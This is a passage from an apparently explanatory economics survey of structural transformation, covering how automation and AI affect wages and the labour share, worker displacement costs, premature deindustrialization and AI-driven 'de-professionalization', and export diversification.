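Automating production tasks widens the wage gap and lowers the labour share. Automating office tasks instead eliminates the wage gap, but everyone's pay falls and workers lose ground to the owners of capital. Four of the five office workers move into production jobs, where they push down the pay of people whose own work no machine can do.

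These numbers apply when the number of people at each level of education is fixed. In Sachs's full model, people can study, and highly skilled researchers improve the machines. When research makes machines better at low-skilled work, the wage gap widens, more people get degrees, and the gap narrows again. If machines later also become good at work that requires a bachelor's degree, people who would have stopped at that degree go on to advanced degrees. Eventually only low-skilled and highly skilled workers remain. In both cases, the labour share falls sharply in the long run.

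Sachs did not fit these simulations to American data, so they are only illustrations. They also assume that anyone can earn an advanced degree and that machines can't replace people who have one. Sachs doubts the second assumption and suggests that inventors of very capable machines may eventually put themselves out of work.

If AI does replace well-paid office work, the demand for graduates is the channel most likely to reverse. In a simplified version of Buera and colleagues' model without income effects, structural transformation raises the skill premium when

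(1 − e) × (goods productivity growth − graduate-heavy services' productivity growth)

is positive, where e is the elasticity of substitution. With e below one, faster productivity growth in those services would therefore lower the premium, though rising incomes would still push it up. The much larger contribution from technology that favours graduates would also reverse if AI replaced graduates inside every industry.

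The effect of pay gaps between industries is harder to predict. Workers would be leaving highly paid industries, the reverse of the movement in Kuznets's example, but this wouldn't necessarily reduce inequality. If the share of workers in the high-wage sector falls from 90% to 50%, the average wage drops from 2.8 to 2.0 and the variance rises from 0.36 to 1. Inequality would fall only if most of the high-wage jobs disappeared, or if high wages came down, as they do in the table above.

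The shift of income towards capital would continue and probably speed up. The industries that have supported the labour share since 1987 are mainly professional services, education and health, where machines have so far replaced few workers. If AI lowered the labour share in professional services from 72.5% to 50%, for example, the overall payroll share would fall by about 3.3 points at the industry's 2011 weight, almost as much as it fell between 1987 and 2011.

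## How workers move between industries and what it costs them

An industry can shrink because workers leave it mid-career, or because young people take jobs elsewhere instead of replacing workers who retire. A farmer's daughter who becomes a nurse changes the industry mix as much as a farmer who retrains as a nurse, but only the farmer gives up skills and seniority built over many years. How much structural transformation hurts workers therefore depends heavily on how much of it happens through mid-career moves.

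### Changing jobs or changing generations

Vindas Quesada (2019) measured both routes in a chapter of *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation* written with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman. They grouped workers into cohorts by date of birth and split the change in each sector's employment share between two censuses into two parts. One part comes from people within a cohort changing sector, and the other comes from entry and retirement, which change each cohort's weight in the workforce. The previous section split the change in the labour share in the same way, but used industries instead of cohorts. The US figures run from 1870 to 2010, and the international sample adds shorter series for 60 other countries.

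| Part of the change due to entry and retirement | All sectors | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53% | 71% | 36% | 41% |
| International sample | 53% | 66% | 23% | 48% |

The people who do switch sectors are mostly young. In *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, an earlier version covering 47 countries, Schoellman and Hobijn (2017) found that half of the movement within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. So less than a quarter of the total shift came from people over 30 changing sector.

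Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, found a similar result for men leaving farming in 52 countries. The share of men in farming fell by 2.11% a year on average, but within a given cohort it fell by only 0.92% a year. The remaining 56% of the decline came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Countries differed a lot, with many Brazilians leaving farming during their working lives, while Indonesian cohorts mostly stayed in the industry where they started and farming shrank as older workers retired.

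This gap between generations may exist because older farmers find it hard to move, or because younger people are better suited to other work. To separate the two explanations, Porzio and colleagues measured how fast men leave farming early in their careers, when barriers to moving should be lowest. The rate was about 1.3% a year, which implies that differences between the cohorts themselves account for almost 40% of the decline.

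Schooling seems to explain a large part of those differences. An extra year of average schooling goes with about 10% less farm employment in a cohort. In Mozambique, schooling stagnated for children who reached school age during the war of independence, and as adults they were more likely to farm than the trend would predict. When Porzio and colleagues used only the changes in schooling that followed education reforms, the estimated effect rose to about 16%, but that figure is not very reliable because the reforms only weakly predict schooling. When schooling makes fewer people willing to farm, farm wages rise and some workers stay. Porzio and colleagues estimate that this cuts schooling's contribution from 40% to about 20%.

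Budi-Ors finds that the children of rural migrants are better educated and less likely to farm than the children of those who stayed, even when the parents had the same schooling and worked in the same sector.

When farming shrinks, some people end up without a job instead of in another industry. *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, which covers 48 mostly developing economies from 1990 to 2018, finds that the overall employment rate falls substantially as agriculture shrinks. Vindas Quesada's calculations leave out this fall because they include only people with jobs.

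### Why speed matters

Suppose people work for 40 years and an industry employs equal numbers at every age. Then 2.5% of its original workers retire each year. Here is what happens if the industry has to lose half its jobs:

| Time available | Original workers who retire | Original workers who must leave early |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.5% | at least 37.5% |
| 10 years | 25% | at least 25% |
| 20 years | 50% | none, if hiring stops |
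| 40 years | 100% | none, and hiring can continue at half the old rate |

A shift between industries that takes forty years can happen entirely through older workers retiring and new workers starting in the growing industries. If it takes five years, at least three-quarters of the lost jobs are held by people who weren't ready to retire. In practice, industries can shrink somewhat faster without layoffs, because people also quit for other reasons and shrinking industries tend to have older workers. Even so, American manufacturing's share of jobs fell by about 27% between 1996 and 2006, roughly as much as retirement alone could have reduced it if factories had hired nobody for a decade.

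Young people also have to anticipate the change. In Vindas Quesada's model, retraining costs speed up structural transformation because they lead new workers to avoid shrinking industries from the start. If the transformation accelerates unexpectedly, more workers compete for service jobs, and service wages fall for the next few decades. Older service workers lose the most relative to the careers they expected, even though they already worked in the growing sector.

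How quickly people move into growing work also depends on how different it is from what they already do. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared how American men responded to electricity, assembly lines and other factory innovations after 1900 with how they responded to information and communication technology (ICT) after 1980. They measured how much an occupation gained when more of its workers were in industries that benefited from the new technology.

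| Occupations tied to the new technology | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative employment | rose quickly by 1920 | rose only after 2000, and half as much overall |
| Relative wages | little change | rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Employment response of men under 30 compared with older men | 21% larger | 124% larger |
| Tasks compared with other occupations | fairly similar | very different |

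A farm labourer could learn to run a factory machine much more easily than a 45-year-old machine operator could become a systems analyst. When experienced workers can't make the move, employers bid up the wages of the few people who have the right skills. Higher wages draw young people into the field, but they take decades to replace the existing workforce.

Adão and colleagues argue against the alternative explanation, slow adoption of computers. If computers had spread slowly, demand would also have risen slowly, but wages rose decades before employment did. This is a good argument, though the evidence for the earlier period is thinner. The census didn't record income before 1940, so the researchers had to use average manufacturing wages, and they applied modern task descriptions to the jobs of 1900.

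### What a lost job costs

Displaced workers are people who lose an established job because a plant closes or a firm makes large cuts. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms had long-term losses averaging 25% of their earnings per year. They used administrative records for a 5% sample in Pennsylvania, and the layoffs happened in the early and mid-1980s, when the state's heavy industry was in deep trouble.

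Earnings losses began before the workers left, probably because failing firms were already cutting hours. The losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with workers' former industry and local labour market conditions. Workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession had similar losses, and five years later they still earned 16% less than comparable workers.

Workers lose more when they are displaced during high unemployment. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that displaced American men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay over the long run if unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A fast shift between industries therefore does more harm, because it pushes more people out of their jobs early and makes them look for work at the same time.

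Besides earning less, displaced workers have less stable jobs, retire earlier and are less likely to have health insurance. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men to death records up to 2006 and found higher death rates among those who had been displaced.

These figures describe workers with long service, who had the most to lose. A 22-year-old who loses a first job after six months will usually lose far less, so the figures don't apply to every job that automation removes.

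### The telephone operators

The best evidence on how automation affects existing workers and people who enter the workforce later comes from the American telephone system. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the switch from operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a board, to dial telephones. Telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women in 1920. The share of employed women whose jobs were at risk was about the same as the share of today's US workforce employed as cashiers or in customer service.

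Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, and often the whole city switched at once, which makes it unusually easy to compare cities that had switched with those that had not. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch.

They used genealogical records to follow the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, including those who changed their names at marriage. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that hadn't switched.

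| Effect of the switch by the next census | All operators | Aged 26 and over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −8 points | −12 to −14 points |
| In any job | −4 points | −7 points |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if still working | +10 points | +6 to +9 points |

These effects look modest partly because most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. Older women were the most likely to have made a career of it, and more than half of those the switch displaced ended up out of work altogether.

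Women who reached working age later did much better. In cities that had switched, the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share in work didn't fall (the estimate is +0.03 points). More of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses instead. The youngest ended up in occupations that paid about 2% less on average.

The estimate of zero has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the data can't quite exclude a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign of lower wages, but couldn't rule out a change of 10%. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work is more convincing evidence, because it was much larger than it would have been if these women had spread across occupations in the usual proportions.

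Most of the extra secretarial work appeared in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that firms find new tasks for people when automation makes workers available. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs, because rates usually went up after a switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. New work doesn't appear automatically, since recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

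Growth in many other entry-level jobs also helped young workers. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior work teaches people the skills they need for better-paid work later. If a technology took over junior tasks in many occupations at once, as AI might, young workers could lose the alternative jobs that protected them in this case.

AT&T, the dominant telephone company, automated call switching abruptly in each city but took nearly a century to do so across the country. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that it took this long because so much of the rest of AT&T's business depended on the operators. Automatic switching also paid off only in larger markets at first. A national average can therefore make a transition look gradual even if the people affected lose their jobs suddenly.

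### Is the China shock a fair guide to automation?

The best-known modern case of a fast shift is the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 1990, and especially after 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets by how much they had specialized in goods that China came to export. Strong American demand could have raised both imports and factory jobs, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to predict each area's exposure. Between 1990 and 2007, more exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Import competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment.

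This method compares places, so it can't measure the effect on the country as a whole. It leaves out any gain that all areas shared, such as the benefit to buyers of cheaper goods.

The surge levelled off around 2010, but in a 2021 follow-up Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that exposed areas still had lower employment rates in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individual workers and found that the number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, though the share of people in work did not. Most of the new jobs were in fairly low-paid services, and they went largely to young adults and immigrants. Few former factory workers took them, and fewer people moved away than one might expect.

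This is close to what happened to the telephone operators and what the cohort figures imply. Places adjust mainly through new workers, while many existing workers never recover what they lost. The effects of trade are a good guide to those of automation here, because a worker of 50 faces much the same problem after losing a job to a machine as to a foreign factory.

Import competition and automation had different effects on total employment in the United States. In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the two across American areas between 1980 and 2007. Areas exposed to Chinese imports lost employment overall. Areas with a lot of routine work that computers could do lost middle-wage jobs but had no net fall in employment. Geography probably explains part of the difference. Furniture and clothing factories clustered in particular towns, and when one closed,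 its managers, cleaners and local suppliers lost work along with the machine operators. Office work that computers could do was spread more widely, and the firms usually stayed open.

Some regional studies find local job losses from industrial robots, which are concentrated in places that make cars and other heavy goods. The speed and local concentration of job losses therefore seem to matter more than whether trade or technology caused them. A town that depends on a large call centre could suffer from AI much as a furniture town suffered from imports, even if losing the same number of jobs across a big city would hardly show up in the statistics.

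## Manufacturing's role in catching up, and premature deindustrialization

The Asian factories that took customers from American furniture towns also gave their own countries a way out of poverty. Japan used industrialization to catch up with the West from the late 19th century, and South Korea and Taiwan did the same from the 1960s. Many economists worry that today's poor countries are moving fewer people into factories than those three did, and are losing factory jobs sooner.

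### What factories offer a poor country

*Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2016) gives three reasons why manufacturing helps poor countries grow. Factories, unlike banks and mines, can employ many people with little schooling. They can sell abroad, so they can expand even if local customers are poor. And their productivity tends to catch up with that of factories in richer countries.

*Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) found that labour productivity in manufacturing converged at about 2.9% a year across 118 countries. It grew faster in countries that started further behind, even without adjusting for differences in policy, schooling or institutions. At that rate, productivity grows about 2 percentage points a year faster in factories half as productive as the leaders, and nearly 7 points faster in those a tenth as productive. Whole economies didn't converge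 in this way, which Rodrik attributed to the small share of workers in poor countries who have factory jobs and to the slow pace of industrialization. The data cover only formal manufacturing, so they leave out unregistered workshops and many small ones.

### Growth within sectors and between them

Productive factories do little for a country's average if hardly anyone works in them. McMillan and Rodrik (2011), in *Globalization, structural change and productivity growth*, therefore split the change in an economy's labour productivity into two parts:

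change in productivity = Σ (starting employment share × change in the sector's productivity) + Σ (final productivity of the sector × change in its employment share).

The within part measures sectors getting better at what they do. The between part measures workers moving to more or less productive sectors. Here is a hypothetical economy with factories and a second sector of farms and petty trade, which produces $2 an hour throughout:

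| | Start | Factories hire | Factories shed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output per hour | $10 | $12 | $15 |
| Factories' share of workers | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Average output per hour | $3.60 | $5.00 | $3.95 |
| Within part | | +$0.40 | +$1.00 |
| Between part | | +$1.00 | −$0.65 |

In an economy where factories shed workers, factory productivity rises by 50%, but average productivity across the economy rises by only 10%. In one where factories hire, factory productivity rises by 20% and the economy-wide average by 39%. Comparing only factory productivity would wrongly suggest that the first economy did better.

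McMillan, Rodrik and Verduzco-Gallo (2014), in *Globalization, Structural Change, and Productivity Growth, with an Update on Africa*, applied the split to nine sectors in 38 countries between 1990 and 2005:

| Labour productivity growth, % a year | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 3.87 | 3.31 | +0.57 |
| Latin America | 1.35 | 2.24 | −0.88 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.86 | 2.13 | −1.27 |
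| High-income countries | 1.46 | 1.54 | −0.09 |

On these figures, workers moving between sectors account for about 60% of Asia's lead in productivity growth over each of the other two developing regions. Latin America had done much better from 1950 to 1975, when its productivity grew by almost 4% a year and about half of that growth came from workers moving to more productive sectors. Trade reforms around 1990 then forced manufacturers to become more efficient. The weakest closed and others cut staff. Many of the workers who lost their jobs probably ended up in less productive services or in informal work, which the state neither registers nor taxes.

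The African figure is a simple average of nine countries and depends heavily on Zambia, which had a within part of 7.6% a year but total growth of −0.3%, implying a between part of −7.9%. Without Zambia, the African average is about −0.4%, and the between part explains roughly a third of Asia's lead instead of three-fifths. Four of the nine countries (Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Mauritius) had a positive between part even in this period. After 2000, the between part turned positive for the region as a whole and supplied nearly half of productivity growth. When McMillan and colleagues gave larger countries more weight, Latin America's between part also turned very slightly positive.

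Martins studied 169 countries and found that improvements within sectors were the main source of growth in most sub-regions. So the movement of workers between sectors helps explain why some regions grew faster than others, but it is seldom the main source of growth.

The split also assumes that every worker who moves reaches the average productivity of the new sector. In Malawi, a miner produced 136 times as much as a farm worker, but much of that output came from expensive equipment, and a mine can't take in thousands of farmers. The gap between manufacturing and farming is more believable: on average in developing regions, a manufacturing worker produces two to four times as much as a farm worker. Even this may exaggerate the gain from moving if factories already employ the most capable workers.

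### Earlier and lower peaks

Premature deindustrialization means that manufacturing's share of employment peaks lower, and at a lower income, than it did in countries that industrialized earlier. Rodrik looked for this in 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012, controlling for income, population and lasting differences between countries.

| Manufacturing employment | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
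| Peak share of workers | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| GDP per person at the peak (1990 international dollars) | $11,048 | $4,273 |

The income at which manufacturing's share peaked fell much more than the peak share itself. These numbers describe a typical country on a fitted curve, and Rodrik admits that 1990 is a somewhat arbitrary dividing line. Manufacturing's share of real output also peaked at a lower income, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

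Regions differed enormously. The next table shows how far manufacturing's share after 2000 stood above or below its level in the 1950s (the 1960s for Africa), for a country with the same income and population:

| Change in manufacturing's share, points | Employment | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (not clearly different from zero) | +4.4 |
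| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

The price mechanism explains the rich countries well, since their factories lost workers without a fall in real output. It can't explain why factories in Latin America and Africa lost output as well as workers.

Rodrik's explanation is trade. A small country has to accept world prices, so its manufacturing employment share moves in the direction of

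manufacturing's productivity growth − productivity growth elsewhere + change in the relative world price of manufactures.

Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in a country's factories and by 1% in the rest of its economy. If nothing else changed, factories would hire. But if better machines abroad and the rise of China push down the relative price of manufactures by 2.5% a year, the value of what a factory worker produces falls by about 0.5% a year relative to other workers. Factories then lose workers, and the country deindustrializes because of changes abroad.

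Countries that mainly export manufactures avoided the fall in real output, as this account predicts. But this is weak evidence at best, because a country whose factories did well for some other reason would also export more manufactures.

Technology may also be weakening the first of Rodrik's three reasons to favour factories. In 40 mostly rich countries, manufacturing's share of low-skilled employment fell by about four percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of high-skilled employment rose slightly. New factories may therefore offer fewer jobs to former farmers than older factories did.

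### Slow farms and a possible revival

Manufacturing can also peak early for reasons other than trade. Huneeus and Rogerson (2024), in *Heterogeneous Paths of Industrialization*, attribute much of the variation between countries to differences in agricultural productivity growth.

In the price model of Ngai and Pissarides, slow progress in farming can cause manufacturing to lose workers even without foreign competition. In the earlier three-sector example, manufacturing gained workers at first only because rapid progress in farming kept average productivity growth above manufacturing's own 2%. If farm productivity grows by 1% a year instead of 3%, the average drops from 2.4% to 1.2%, and manufacturing loses workers from the start.

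Both explanations could easily be true of the same country, but they have different consequences for policy. A government might try to help its factories compete if cheap imports are to blame. If the cause is slow progress in farming, a small manufacturing sector is mostly a symptom, and helping farmers produce more would do more good.

The decline may not be permanent either. Rodrik doubted that a country's manufacturing share would rise again after falling, because this had rarely happened. But *A Manufacturing (Re)Naissance?* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2022) used newer data and described a revival of manufacturing in parts of the developing world.

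### Whether services can replace factories

In 2016 Rodrik was sceptical of growth led by services. Finance and information technology are productive and can sell abroad, but they need educated workers. Most other services improve slowly or depend on local customers, who have to get richer before they can buy more. That limits growth in the shops and hotels described in *Skipping the Factory*, for example. By 2026, however, he had become more hopeful about productivity in services.

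The strongest challenge to the idea that manufacturing is special comes from Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026), in a reassessment also titled *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*. Using data on 68 countries from 1990 to 2018 that include self-employed and informal workers, they found no unconditional convergence in manufacturing, but a modest amount in farming and in market services, which include shops, transport, finance and business services.

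The disagreement with Rodrik's 2013 result persists when both datasets cover the same 48 countries from 1995 to 2005, so the choice of countries and years doesn't explain it. Herrendorf and colleagues attribute it to the older data, which come from surveys of formal firms. In poor countries, such firms often employ people off the books. If a factory with 100 workers reports 80 of them and later reports only 64, its measured productivity rises by 25% even though its output and workforce haven't changed. Measured productivity grew faster in countries where the surveys came to cover a smaller share of workers, and the convergence disappears without the countries where coverage fell most.

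This is a convincing reply on convergence. Herrendorf and colleagues also compared how far poor countries' productivity lags behind that of rich ones in each sector. In 1990 they were about equally far behind in manufacturing and market services, and further behind in farming. By 2018 the gap was smaller in market services than in manufacturing. So moving people out of farming may matter more for a country's average productivity than whether they go into manufacturing or market services.

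The arguments about exports and unskilled workers still hold. Factories can sell worldwide, unlike services such as haircuts. By Rodrik's count, nearly all the countries that grew by at least 4.5% a year for three decades industrialized quickly, and the exceptions were a few small countries rich in natural resources. That record doesn't rule out such fast growth led by services, but no large country has yet achieved it.

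### The risk of "premature de-professionalization"

Skilled services that can be exported, such as programming and accounting, look like the best substitute for factories. In the World Bank working paper *Generative AI*, Liu (2024) warns that AI may block this route too. Liu calls the danger "premature de-professionalization", meaning that employment in skilled services would peak lower, and at a lower income level, than without AI.

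Liu's model has four sectors: agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are finance, information technology and professional work. Everything else counts as low-skill, including schools and hospitals, because they trade little across borders and use less digital technology. Labour is the only input, workers can move freely, and everyone earns the same wage. Without trade, a sector's employment share grows at the rate

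(income elasticity − e) × growth of real income − (1 − e) × the sector's productivity growth,

where e is the elasticity of substitution. Liu sets e at 0.5 and the income elasticity of high-skill services at 1.6. With productivity growth of 2% a year, those services gain workers as long as real income grows by more than 0.9% a year. If AI raises their productivity growth to 3%, real income has to grow by more than 1.4%. Income growth slows over time in the model because of cost disease, so with AI it falls below the threshold sooner and the peak comes earlier.

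Liu simulated three versions of AI over 100 years:

| What AI changes | Real income after 100 years, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth in high-skill services rises by 1 point | +2.4% |
| The same, plus 0.4 points in every other sector | +19% |
| The same, plus new products that increase demand for high-skill services | +28% |

In the third version, high-skill services reach a higher peak than they would have without AI, then decline faster. Premature de-professionalization therefore depends on AI making skilled work more productive without creating much new demand for it.

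The model's real income figures are useful only for ranking the versions, because they measure satisfaction on a partly arbitrary scale. With Liu's parameters, real income rises by about a third in the first year, while productivity averaged across workers rises by about 7.5%.

Trade makes the danger greater for a small country. If AI lowers the world price of accounting services and local accountants don't become correspondingly more productive, the country stops selling those services and eventually imports them. If the same happens in manufacturing, only farming, other commodities and low-skill services remain. A country that adopts AI early could instead gain an advantage in skilled services. This reasoning extends Rodrik's argument about the effect of cheaper manufactured goods on factories to the effect of AI on office work.

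Several of the model's assumptions make its warning stronger or weaker than the evidence justifies:

- High-skill services lose ground eventually even without AI, because Liu assumes that low-skill services have both the highest income elasticity and the slowest productivity growth. The elasticity for high-skill services is hard to estimate, since businesses buy most of them and household surveys miss those purchases.
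- The model leaves out sales between businesses, so it may understate how much demand for skilled services grows when they get cheaper.
- It also leaves out capital, so it can't show income moving from workers to the owners of AI.
- The worry is about losing well-paid jobs, but everyone in the model earns the same. The claim that those jobs pay better comes from other data.

The number of jobs at stake is also fairly small so far. High-skill services employ 13% to 20% of workers in rich countries, but at most 4% in lower-middle-income and low-income countries. Even India and the Philippines, known for exporting these services, employ no more than 3% of their workers in them. Most poor countries would lose a possible future source of good jobs rather than a large existing one.

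The most direct test would repeat Rodrik's comparison of peaks for high-skill services, using data from before and after AI spread. Liu notes that the employment share of these services had already stalled in several countries, including Mexico and Viet Nam, but the stall came too early to be good evidence about generative AI. The test will need many more years of data.

Researchers could find out sooner by tracking prices and sales. If AI makes outsourced programming 30% cheaper and foreign customers buy only 10% more, the exporting country will probably need fewer programmers. If they buy twice as much, it may need more. Researchers could also test the model's prediction that countries slow to adopt AI will lose exports by comparing them with similar countries that adopt it quickly.

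Evidence on whether AI replaces skilled workers or makes them more useful would help too. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy that imports AI for use in its formal businesses. In the model, a fall in the price of AI weakens demand for formal workers and pushes people towards informal work if AI replaces those workers, but creates formal jobs and raises wages if AI complements them. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, which economists can estimate from hiring at firms that adopt AI, without waiting decades for an industry to peak.

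## Diversification: how concentrated an economy's production is

A country diversifies when its employment, output or exports spread more evenly over more industries, and concentrates when the opposite happens. This is separate from the argument about manufacturing, which concerns the sector a country's workers should be in. There is good evidence that poor countries diversify as they get richer, but economists disagree about whether rich countries then concentrate again.

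An economy diversifies when its activity spreads more evenly across sectors, whichever sectors grow. Suppose farming employs 60% of workers, and manufacturing and services employ 20% each. If services later employ 60% and the other two employ 20% each, the economy has changed a great deal, but employment is exactly as concentrated as before.

A country's exports can also be much more concentrated than its production as a whole. According to figures in *Stages of Diversification Revisited* (Bahar, Bustos and Yıldırım, 2024), natural resources made up 91% of Nigeria's exports on average between 1995 and 2020, but resource income beyond the cost of extraction equalled only 16% of GDP. Most of the work of providing Nigerians with food, schooling and haircuts doesn't show up in export data.

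### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all industries:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Squaring and adding industry shares of 60%, 20% and 20% gives an index of 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Three equal shares give 0.33, and a single industry gives 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the "effective number" of industries, which is 2.3 for the unequal shares and 3 for the equal ones.

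Two other common measures are the Gini coefficient, applied to industries instead of people, and the Theil index, which also rises as shares become more unequal. All three depend on how finely statisticians divide the economy. A country that exports only electronics looks completely concentrated if electronics is one category, but fairly diversified if it is split into a hundred.

### Two stages of diversification

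In the best-known study, *Stages of Diversification*, Imbs and Wacziarg (2003) found that countries first diversify and then, fairly late in development, start to specialize again. They used employment data for whole economies, and both employment and value-added data for 28 manufacturing industries. The full sample covered 99 countries between 1969 and 1997.

They estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead of assuming it. They took all observations within a band of income, estimated how concentration changed with income within each country, and recorded the fitted value at the middle of the band. Then they moved the band up by $25 and repeated the calculation. The result was a lopsided U, in which rich countries become more concentrated again but never as concentrated as poor ones.

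The curve turns at about $9,000 per person in 1985 dollars, roughly Ireland's income in 1992. *Stages of Diversification* (2011), a blog summary of the paper, notes that small open economies turned at lower incomes, about $2,500 in Singapore and $5,800 in Cyprus. In *Policies for economic diversification* (2005), Rodrik pointed out that no Latin American country had yet reached the turning point.

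The move from farms to services can't fully explain the U. With only three broad sectors, that move would almost inevitably produce one, because the HHI is high when 80% of workers are in farming, low halfway through the transformation, and high again when 80% are in services. But the U remained when Imbs and Wacziarg left out agriculture, and it also appeared within manufacturing.

### Why concentration might fall and then rise

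A growing country could diversify because people with more money buy a wider range of things, and local producers supply many of them. Capital accumulation could also help. Starting a new industry is expensive and risky, but with more capital, investors can finance more industries at once, so the failure of one industry ruins fewer investors.

Risk may help explain the later specialization too. The economist Gilles Saint-Paul argued that countries with poor access to financial markets diversify their production as a form of insurance. Once people can spread their risks by holding foreign assets, the country no longer needs that insurance and can specialize.

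Trade costs offer another explanation. Suppose a chair costs $10 to make at home and $8 abroad. If transport adds 40% to the foreign price, the imported chair costs $11.20 and the local factory survives. If transport adds only 10%, the import costs $8.80 and the factory closes. Falling trade costs therefore narrow the range of goods a country makes, while rising productivity widens it by making more local producers competitive. A country diversifies first and specializes later if the productivity effect is stronger at low incomes and the trade effect is stronger at higher ones. In the working-paper version of their study, Imbs and Wacziarg (2000) built a model in which trade costs change with development.

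In *Economic Integration and Structural Change*, Imbs, Montenegro and Wacziarg (2012) looked at where industries are located within each country. They found that regions become less alike as a developing country diversifies, and more alike as a rich country specializes. They argue that regions first integrate with each other, so that one can concentrate on cloth and another on food, which makes the country more diverse. Later, in their account, the country integrates with world markets and specializes in what it does best. This explains the regional evidence well, but other forces could produce the same pattern. Imbs and Wacziarg wrote "We don't really know why" about the two stages in slides from the same year.

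### Whether rich countries really specialize again

Export data allow a finer test, because customs records distinguish thousands of products. Cadot, Carrère and Strauss-Kahn (2011), in *Export Diversification*, used data on 4,991 product lines and 156 countries from 1988 to 2006. They also found that concentration falls and then rises as countries get richer, with the turning point at an income of about $25,000 per person in 2005 dollars. That was roughly Ireland's income in 1996, so the two studies agree fairly closely.

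They also split the Theil index into two parts:

Theil index = concentration among products exported + ln(all products / products exported).

If a country goes from exporting 1,000 of the 4,991 products to exporting 2,000, the second part falls from 1.61 to 0.91. Most of the diversification in poorer countries came from exporting new products, and countries with incomes of $5,000 to $10,000 added the most. Beyond the turning point, countries dropped products faster than they added new ones. Many of the dropped products were textiles, leather and other goods that no longer suited a rich country's workers and capital, and countries seem to have kept exporting them for years after they stopped being a good fit.

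*Overall trade specialization and economic development* (De Benedictis, Gallegati and Tamberi, 2009) casts doubt on the second stage. It studied manufactured exports from 39 countries between 1985 and 2001 and found that countries kept diversifying as they got richer, though more slowly at high incomes. It compared each country's exports with the mix of world exports, while the HHI compares them with equal shares. If electronics grows from 10% to 20% of every country's exports, each country's HHI will usually rise, even though no country has become more specialized relative to the rest. The paper found a less consistent pattern with measures like the HHI.

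Bahar and colleagues reproduced the original U and then tested what it depends on. Here are their estimates of the HHI for exports from 1995 onwards, using 2-digit categories (such as knitted clothing) and 6-digit ones (such as knitted men's coats made of synthetic fibres):

| Countries and categories | HHI at $2,000 per person | Lowest HHI | HHI at $50,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 2-digit | 0.28 | 0.12 (at $35,400) | 0.20 |
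| All countries, 6-digit | 0.19 | 0.04 (at $35,400) | 0.10 |
| Without resource-rich countries, 2-digit | 0.20 | 0.08 (at $23,400) | 0.09 |
| Without resource-rich countries, 6-digit | 0.11 | 0.01 (at $55,000) | 0.02 |

Without countries such as Kuwait and Norway, the U-shaped curve becomes almost L-shaped. When the finest categories are also used, exports keep diversifying up to an income of about $55,000, which is higher than that of nine-tenths of the sample. Bahar and colleagues conclude that rich countries may concentrate on a few broad clusters, such as electronics, while making a growing variety of products within them. But finer categories do not have this effect by themselves. In the full sample, the HHI rises even more steeply from its lowest point with 6-digit categories than with 2-digit ones.

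Resource exporters also can't fully explain Cadot and colleagues' result. Their Theil index estimates put up to 23 countries beyond the turning point, and of these only Norway is on Bahar and colleagues' list of resource-rich countries. Cadot and colleagues report that all the countries beyond the turning point became more concentrated over time.

For the original production data, Imbs and Wacziarg required figures for at least 27 of the 28 manufacturing industries. This rule excluded France in many years because two industries were missing, but kept Argentina in 1975, which reported production in four industries and zeros in the other 24. Those zeros are almost certainly missing figures. When Bahar and colleagues treated all zeros as missing, the sample fell from 67 countries to 48 and the U became much shallower.

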